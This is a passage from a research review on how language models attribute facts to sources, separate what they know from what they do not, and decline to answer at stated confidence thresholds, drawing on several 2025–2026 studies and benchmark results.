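Another experiment tested memorising a title separately from using it. When the researchers repeated the passive training, the model could name 75% of the invented documents after seeing their full text, but only 6% after seeing a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%. A model can therefore store the link between a document and its title without being able to use it when answering a question.

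Even a model trained to cite its sources may cite a document other than the one it learned a fact from. Asked when Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season ended, the model correctly answered May 19 but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen. The date came from an invented document about intramural sports, and the model probably learned it there.

Citation accuracy was still improving when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original, so adding more would probably improve it further. But pretraining can involve trillions of tokens, and seven times as much synthetic text would be extremely expensive at that scale. Khalifa and colleagues suggest indexing only sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

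### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also learn to give more weight to some sources during training without being able to name them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of famous people with aliases. They fine-tuned a model on questions about the aliases and on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag that marks the source and "xyz" is the alias. For this definition, the answer to the training question "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in the training questions, while those with a second tag never did.

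In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first round. The second round didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

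The effect disappeared when each tag was right only half the time. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on a false definition with the good tag more than on a true one with the bad tag. Training on trusted sources could therefore help a model resist misinformation, but it would also make the model more vulnerable to false statements from sources that are usually right.

The experiments also suggest that a model can learn from a source's reliability without keeping a usable record of the source. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity during a question to predict which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but did no better than chance with the usual word order. That failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, but it is evidence against the model looking up the tag before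 it answers.

The researchers can't fully explain the effect. When they asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with definitions under a new tag than with those under the reliable one. All the data were artificial, so it is unclear how strongly models respond to real signs of reliability, such as a web address.

Later work has found related effects with labels in the prompt. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trains models on multiple-choice questions with a cue that marks the right option with a set probability. The training answers are always correct, but a reliable cue can come to control the model's behavior. Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always have the intended effect. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. *When Models Defer to Wrong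 Answers* (2026) reports large differences between models. As a misleading source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model went from following it 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4 changed little.

### Text that could come from a document or from memory

If a document in the prompt was also in the training data, a model may reproduce its content from memory while appearing to read it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that both routes can lead to identical text, so no one can tell them apart by looking at the output. They looked for a difference in the internal activity of nine open models. Each model wrote a continuation with a passage in its prompt and another without it. At selected layers, the researchers measured how far the passage had moved the model's internal state along a chosen direction v:

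shift = (h_with - h_without) · v

A classifier then used these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across models. Signals that don't require access to the model's internal layers, such as how probable the passage was or how much it changed the output, performed close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.60.

Yu and colleagues stress that this result does not identify the source of any particular sentence. A model may read a passage carefully even if it saw the same passage in training. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers treated Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen and text from after February 2018 as unseen, but all nine models came out years later and may have trained on both. The classifier could partly be separating older text from newer text. On another set of Wikipedia passages, its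 AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.55, which the researchers attribute to how that set was put together.

### Telling its own words from the user's

A simpler test of source memory is whether a model can remember which words it wrote and which it was shown. Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring in people. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair task from human research for six open models with 12 billion parameters or more. In some trials the model received two words and had to repeat the second, and in others it received one word and made up the second. It then judged whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

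When the question came immediately, every model identified all of its own words. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% for one small model to 100% for some larger ones. Many of the errors occurred when a model had failed to copy the supplied word correctly.

The pattern reversed when the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own (chance was 50%). Most of the models could hardly distinguish the two sources and tended to label words as supplied. This error is more worrying in a long conversation, because a model that mistakes its own guess for something the user said may build on it as if it were established.

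Telling the models after each judgment whether it was right brought both figures to about 57%. But one small model began to give the wrong source systematically. Llama 3.3, the most accurate model without feedback, became better at telling the sources apart in the shorter test, but then tended to be more confident when it was wrong (its confidence had an AUROC of 0.34).

Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default limit on conversation length, so some early word pairs may have dropped out of the prompt. If so, some errors reflect missing text rather than a failure to monitor sources. Remembering who supplied a word in a conversation is also a different task from remembering which training document a fact came from.

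### Removing a source to test the model's account

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested causal citation directly. They gave a model a question along with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They then removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

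Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on. The researchers scored these lines by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of other suggestions that it left uncredited. A model that credits every suggestion, or none, scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it scored (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53.

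The CREDIT training method uses the results of the removal test as labels. It keeps the model's reasoning and answer, and corrects only the final line, which states what the answer relied on. On user suggestions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Crediting every suggestion that matches the answer would also score fairly well, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer without the suggestion. On the harder test, which includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, the Qwen model scored 0.77, so it had learned to do more than notice agreement.

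Teaching the Qwen model to admit an influence in its reasoning was not enough, as it then scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in its final reply, the part the user sees. CREDIT also carried over only partly to other kinds of information, and it hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and the influential one was another AI's answer, the Qwen models credited that answer in only 8% to 9% of cases.

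Some of the information needed to report a source seems to be available inside the model. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied the stored results of processing earlier text, which a model consults when it writes each new token. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. Replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. Replacing the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run with a different document changed the report every time, even though the wording of the question and answer stayed the same.

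The models were therefore not just rereading the document and checking whether it matched their answer. But these figures don't measure accuracy, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the model had originally given the expected report. The stored state might also record only that a relevant document was available, not whether the model used it. When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the expected report was that the answer came from the document. Under Zhou and colleagues' removal test, that report would be a false attribution, since the models also answered "Paris" without the document. The removal test can be wrong too, because a model could read an answer from a document even if it would have known the answer anyway.

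### Finding the source with an outside tool

A separate program can also search the training data for the source of an answer. *NanoKnow* mentions OLMoTrace and FASTTRACK, which match a model's output to training text by shared wording or similar meaning. They may find a document on the right topic that doesn't contain the relevant fact.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test for this mistake. They created 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects and continued pretraining nine open models on them. They also wrote paraphrases of each article, which count as correct sources, and near-copies with the key facts removed or changed, which do not. They asked the models questions about the articles and used search tools to rank documents by how likely they were to support each response.

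The paper's own tool learns from pairs of responses and correct documents, and its examples of wrong documents include the near-copies. It can use the model's internal activity as well as the text. The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten documents. The middle column gives results for the best of 11 standard search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question.

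| Question | Best standard search | Trained tool |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Many words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The trained tool was clearly better, but even for plain questions it left the correct source out of the top ten almost a quarter of the time. Real training data would be harder to search because they contain far more documents, many of which repeat the same facts. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports a response but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

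### Choosing between the two, and the cost to privacy

A model that cites from memory can give a source with its answer without searching. Huang and colleagues estimate that a standard method with retrieved documents uses about 130 times as many input tokens per question. In their tests, citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved documents when the search results were poor and worse when they were good. Combining the two generally worked best.

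The main drawback is that a wrong citation looks like a right one until someone opens the document. An outside tool doesn't depend on the model's own account, but it needs the training data, which usually only the developer has. For most readers, a supporting citation to a current document is more useful than a causal one to an old training page. An applicant, for example, mainly needs to see this year's entry requirements. Causal evidence matters more to someone auditing the system, for instance to check whether it uses the documents it receives. Rerunning the question without each document is more trustworthy for this than asking the model, though every document requires another run. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks in high-stakes settings, because users might take a model's statement that it relied on no documents as proof that it answered from its own knowledge.

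Tracing claims to training data can also expose private or proprietary text. Huang and colleagues expect a model trained to cite from memory to reveal more of what it has memorised, but leave open how large the added risk is. The title of a cited document alone could reveal that a particular person's complaint or medical record was in the training data. The risk is more direct in one version of source-aware training, where the model writes out the rest of the source document before giving its identifier.

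Developers could filter out sensitive documents before training or remove their identifiers. They could also use differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights, but a model would then have trouble learning to cite individual documents. Indexing only public reference works would avoid much of the risk but would leave claims learned from other documents without a source. An outside tool also reveals training text whenever it displays a match, but a developer can let only auditors use it, whereas a model that cites from memory may reveal its sources to anyone who asks.

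## How well models can separate what they know from what they do not

Yona and colleagues doubt that a model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. They conjecture that models lack the information to tell truths from errors one by one. They also argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from storing more facts, with little improvement in recognizing which facts are missing. If near-perfect separation were possible, a model could withhold its errors and still give almost all of its correct answers, and readers would rarely need a hedge or a less specific answer on simple factual questions.

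### What it costs to make fewer errors

Yona and colleagues used a simulation, rather than a real model's answers, to estimate what is lost when a model declines to answer. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1. They drew scores for right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans toward high values, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution, which leans toward low ones. The two overlap heavily, as in the real confidence scores that Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2025. Yona and colleagues then rescaled the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come from the overlap.

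To draw the curve, they raised a threshold from 0 to 1 and had the simulated model decline every answer that scored below it. At each threshold they plotted the share of all questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly. The curve starts at 75% right and 25% wrong and ends with no questions answered.

The point they highlight is easy to check by hand. On the original scores, the share of wrong answers above a threshold x is (1 - x)^1.3. Cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% means letting through only a fifth of the wrong answers, so

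(1 - x)^1.3 = 0.2, which gives x = 0.71.

The share of right answers below that threshold is 0.71^1.8, or about 54%. In the simulated data, it was 52%. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines 59, including 39 it would have answered correctly.

The AUROC of these scores also happens to be 0.71. Yona and colleagues report that the loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These figures change little with the choice of Beta distributions. The table compares them with the results for two bell curves of equal width, placed far enough apart to give the same AUROC. The last column uses the same bell curves with a stricter target.

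| AUROC | Right answers lost, simulation | Right answers lost, bell curves | Right answers lost if only 5% of the answers given may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | below 5% | 7% | 11% |

The stricter target matters because the 5% in the simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Per 100 questions, the model gives 41 answers, and 5 of those are wrong, or about 12%. Someone who relies on the answers would probably care more about the 12%, and reducing it to 5% at an AUROC of 0.71 would leave almost no answers. A looser target loses far fewer right answers. With the bell curves, cutting errors from 25% of questions to 10% loses 30% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and 11% at 0.85.

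Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA runs allow a similar calculation for a real model, GPT-5-mini. When told that only correct answers counted, it got about 22% of questions right and 77% wrong. Without that instruction, declining to answer removed about 27% of those right answers and about 73% of the errors. If the model's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. Reducing errors to 5% of questions would then remove about 61% of the right answers, leaving fewer than 9 right answers per hundred questions. This loss is larger than in the simulation, despite the better AUROC, because GPT-5-mini starts with three times as many errors as the simulated model.

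### Measurements of discrimination

In the studies Yona and colleagues review, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 across 30 model-task combinations. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which are closer to the obscure facts that models most often get wrong.

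Newer measurements are somewhat higher for some kinds of question. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of estimating confidence in GPT-4.1's answers, three of which are shown in the table. The random forest is a small statistical model trained to predict whether an answer is right.

| Method | SciQ (science exam questions) | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
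|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Discrimination depends on the questions as well as the model. The best score on exam questions is well above 0.85, but no method in the comparison scores above 0.78 on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

AUROCs are also high on multiple-choice medical questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tests six models that assign a probability to the option they choose, and their AUROCs range from 0.78 to 0.90. The paper also reports how often the models were wrong when they were at least 90% confident, which is more useful for choosing a threshold. The best model, JEV 1.13, was that confident on 877 of 1,273 questions and got 1.7% of them wrong. Kev 4B got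 3.0% wrong, but was that confident on only 199 questions. Solar Decide was that confident on 1,017 questions and got 10.8% wrong.

Stated confidence does less well, even on a familiar exam. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports how well it works for 33 leading models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81, the later Opus 4.7 0.79, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77. A model's average can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini scored 0.84 on applied subjects but about 0.64 on both science and formal subjects, so a single confidence threshold would work much better in some subjects than in others.

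So results can exceed 0.85, at least for exam questions with a few fixed options. But none of these results reaches 0.95, and those for obscure facts are within or below the range that Yona and colleagues describe.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also fail to notice that a question can't be answered as it stands. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They sort the questions into six groups:

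- Answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail wouldn't help.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- Underspecified context: the accompanying text lacks a necessary detail.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user means, as with the two films called *Casino Royale*.

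A model earns credit for any response that avoids a definitive answer, including a caveat or a partial answer. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model earns credit. A small Llama model judges the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Average recall was almost the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, although larger models usually do much better on standard tests.

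Training affected recall more than model size did. Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had released after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally raised recall, except on questions with underspecified context, where fine-tuning lowered it sharply. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered recall overall. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches a model to give a clear-cut answer even when the question does not allow one.

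The researchers also compared two models that had extra training in reasoning with the models they were built from. Recall fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Some of those questions were ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problem anyway. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its recall stayed level or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

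The choice of reward probably does more harm than reinforcement learning itself. Arora and colleagues' GracefulRL model, which received some reward in training for a safe fallback, scored higher on the same collection than a standard instruction-tuned model of its size. The models in the original experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the weak effect of scale may not hold for current models.

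These results bear only indirectly on the conjecture about discrimination. A model must understand the question to detect that the dog's weight is missing, but it doesn't need to judge its own memory. It could become excellent at detecting missing information and still be unable to identify which of its memorized birthdays are wrong.

### Right answers, errors and abstentions in current models

Yona and colleagues plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most of the models answer nearly every question and make many errors. Those that make fewer errors decline many questions and give fewer right answers. No model combines many right answers with few errors, which the researchers take as a sign that models can't distinguish what they know from what they don't well enough to do both.

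Later results come closer to that corner. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks models 6,000 questions in subjects such as law, health and software, which they must answer from memory. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model can therefore have a rate of 88% and still answer most questions correctly.

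The table converts published scores into shares of all questions. The figures for the first version of the test come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which covers the November 2025 launch, and Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Those for the second version come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The second version drops questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

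| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the second version, 54 out of 100. The score is low mainly because the model often declined or gave a partial answer, though Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) interprets it as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions, and about 7% of its full answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers but made more than four times as many errors.

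A model can abstain more or less often without any change in how well it separates what it knows from what it does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on the public part of this test, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Their net scores are the same within the margin of error. The newer model may simply have a lower confidence threshold for answering.

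The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon is harder to explain that way. Argon gave almost as many right answers as the older model but cut errors from 41% to 7%. With bell curves and an AUROC of 0.85, a model that knew only what Gemini 3 Pro knew could have kept about 38% right at that error rate, not 51%. So Argon either knows more than Gemini 3 Pro or separates right answers from wrong ones unusually well, and the published scores don't show which. The missing figure is how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all:

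- If it would get 55% right, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro, its AUROC would be about 0.96.
- If it would get 63% right, its AUROC would be about 0.89.
- If it would get 70% right, its AUROC would be about 0.82.

In the first case, Argon would already have achieved the level that Yona and colleagues consider unattainable. In the last, it would fall within their range and withhold 19 correct answers per hundred questions. The last case is quite plausible, since GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions on the same test correctly and did not fully answer another 18%.

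### Information that a model has but does not use

Yona and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their conjecture. Training may lead models to represent whether a statement is true, in which case low AUROCs could reflect poor methods of reading out that information. Better methods would then let models decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong while withholding far fewer correct answers, and settling for hedging would be a mistake.

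A low score for any single method is weak evidence that a model lacks information about whether its answers are correct. The most direct support comes from a comparison of methods on GPT-4.1. Asking the model about its SimpleQA answers gave an AUROC of 0.63, while a random forest reached 0.78, so the usual way of asking missed much of the available signal. The best method also changes with the questions. Asking the model worked far better than semantic entropy on SciQ and far worse on SimpleQA.

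*AbstentionBench* reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definitive final answer. Counting the reasoning as part of the response raised recall but also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep doubting its answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without many more wrongful abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that the models could already recognize some of these questions and needed instructions to abstain.

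Fine-tuning can also improve a model's knowledge of its own limits, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to new subjects. The gains from RLCR training on HotpotQA carried over to other datasets. After the same training on mathematics, however, a similar model was barely above chance at recognizing its limits on other kinds of question. Even the better results only reach about the bottom of the usual range.

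Internal signals can also be misleading. Son and colleagues found that a model's activity changes in a recognizable way when it is about to decline to answer, but this change only indicates a coming refusal and doesn't show whether the answer would have been right. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes for detecting truth directly often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite some of these studies for the opposing view. Both uses are fair, because a probe that works on one dataset and fails on another shows that the model holds some information about truth, but not in a single form that works everywhere.

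Confident errors, such as saying that Obama was born in Chicago, are a more serious problem for the optimists, because they can look much like real recall inside the model. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues, in which training models to confess to deliberate violations did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. That may be why, but the training might instead have failed to teach the models to use information they had.

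Some errors must be undetectable from a model's internal state. If the only obituary in the training data gives the wrong birth year, a model that learned it perfectly has nothing to indicate that the year is wrong. The share of such errors limits how high AUROC can go, and nobody knows how large that share is.

Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical proofs that no computable model can learn every truth or verify every statement. These proofs rule out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that declines most of what it doesn't know. They also don't imply that AUROC is limited to 0.85, or to any other value, on the questions people ask.

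The optimists need only a signal that works on most questions, not the single representation of truth covering every obscure fact that Yona and colleagues demand. On exam questions, existing signals are good enough for a model to decline without losing many correct answers. On obscure facts, better methods have raised AUROC to nearly 0.80, and further progress seems likely, but no published work yet shows that 0.95 is achievable.

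### A test that could settle the disagreement

The most informative experiment would run one model twice on the same obscure questions, once requiring it to answer everything and once allowing it to decline. Comparing the two runs would show how many right answers the model gives up for each error it avoids. Artificial Analysis could do this with one extra run per model, and the result for Gemini 4 Argon would show which of the three estimates above is closest.

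Researchers would then need to train the best available confidence signal on some subjects and test it on others, with full access to the model's internal activity. An AUROC of 0.95 or more on the new subjects would refute the conjecture for practical purposes. A score that high on the training subjects alone would show that the information exists, but that developers have to learn to read it separately for each subject. If the score stayed near 0.85 even on the training subjects, however much data and computing power the researchers added, the conjecture would be much more convincing, though no experiment could prove that a better method will never exist.

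If a test combines national capitals with the birthdays of private people, a model can get a high AUROC by being sure about every capital and unsure about every birthday, even if it cannot tell which birthdays it got right. The test should therefore compare questions of similar difficulty, such as the birthplaces of equally obscure tennis players. Labels for refusal tuning are also least reliable on questions like these.

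Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of right answers against errors, because a single AUROC or a single threshold can hide how many right answers are lost at the error rate someone needs. A new method should keep more right answers than the old one at the same error rate. Otherwise, it may only be declining more often. They also recommend testing the model on other tasks, since training it to decline obscure questions can make it evasive about well-known facts and less helpful with reasoning or code.

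## Whether models decline at the confidence level they are told to use

Even a model with a good signal of which answers are right could serve both a pharmacy and a pub quiz only if each could set how confident the model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence as a number in the prompt. This works only if changing the number changes which questions the model answers.

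### What obeying a threshold requires

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon sets out three requirements for a model to decline at the confidence threshold it is given. The model must have the option to decline, it must compare the threshold with a probability that its answer is correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A model that meets only the first requirement may decline very often, but at the same rate whatever the threshold.

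A tester can't see the model's estimates directly but can check whether its answers are consistent with obeying the threshold. If the estimates for three questions are 60%, 80% and 95%, the model should answer all three at t = 0.5, two at 0.75 and one at 0.9. Coverage therefore can't rise as t rises, and a question declined at one threshold must stay declined at every higher one. A model that fails this check isn't obeying the threshold, unless reading a higher threshold somehow changes its estimates. Passing proves little, since a model that declines everything also passes.

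### One added line against the threshold itself

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability and gives the score for abstaining. In a second version, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often these models and two others, included for comparison, abstained on the same 500 trivia questions.

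| Model | "I abstain" line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| | Yes | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 10% | 53% | 54% | 59% |
| | Yes | 53% | 88% | 89% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another.

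The consistency check gave a similar result. Without the added line, each checkpoint declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one. This happened on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the checkpoint.

With the line, decisions were almost always consistent, but mainly because the models declined nearly everything. If the models were obeying the rule, their confidence estimates must have been very low and badly wrong, because applying the threshold to properly calibrated confidence would have let them answer 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, with 71% of the answers right. Abstention also had little room to rise because it started so high. But four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line didn't respond much either, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

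Moon tested the second requirement separately by telling the models the probability that their answer was correct. Each prompt showed a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", then stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer if the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer, so they could apply the rule a little better in the abstract. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 even when the prompt included the question and its answer, but with the "I abstain" line its actual abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

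The evidence on the third requirement is less clear. On average, the checkpoints withheld more correct answers than they would have if they had declined the same number of questions based on a separate measure of their confidence. The size of this difference, and for some checkpoints its direction, depended on the grading program and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

### Larger models with point penalties

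Several larger models have shown the same insensitivity, so it may not be due only to small models being bad at following such instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their framework, RiskEval, awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100.

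The models declined about as often whatever the penalty was. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should have declined most questions. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

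When Wang and colleagues instead applied the right threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence afterwards, the model's score rose from -0.54 to -0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not used when deciding whether to answer. But declining every question would have scored 0, so the model's confidence was still too high for penalties this severe.

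*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that told the model it would be rewarded for abstaining as well as penalized for errors. A right answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1, as in TruthRL, so a reward of g for abstaining sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + g)/2. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on 14,267 PopQA questions. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence, and the researchers set its reasoning to the minimum.

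| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None announced | 50% | 85% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 60% |

Announcing any reward cut coverage by 16 points, while quadrupling the reward cut it by only 4 more. In another run, the researchers kept the reward at 0.4 and raised the penalty for an error to 100, which moves the threshold from 70% to above 99%. The model still answered 69% of the questions. As in Moon's results, presenting abstaining as a worthwhile option mattered much more than the value the prompt assigned to it.

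The full I-CALM prompt adds five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With a reward of 0.4, these lowered coverage from 69% to 56% and raised the share of answers that were right from 58% to 64%. The prompt from Zong and colleagues can therefore make a model more careful, and most of the answers it withholds would have been wrong. But it only makes the model more cautious in general, and an operator who needs 90% accuracy still can't get it by asking. Simply permitting a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain far too often, and reduced the coverage of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 0.2%.

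Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and allowed models to abstain. They measured errors on questions that each model had consistently solved with the right option present. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13% of the time whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the penalty. A right answer was worth 4 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering rose only from 11% to 33%, and a model that noticed the missing answer should have abstained at any of these penalties. The effect of the prompt's wording is more informative. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt only described the penalty, and 9% when it also warned that there might be no valid option.

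### Models that do respond to a stated threshold

The main contrary evidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions. They prompted each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain by outputting 5 if the estimate was below T%. They varied T from 0 to 100, and abstention rose with T in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

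The researchers had already measured each model's confidence without an abstention option, by reading the probabilities it gave to the four answers and recalibrating them. They could then estimate the threshold at which a model with confidence C is equally likely to answer or abstain. For an obedient model, this threshold equals C. For GPT-4o it was roughly

1.8 × C - 98.

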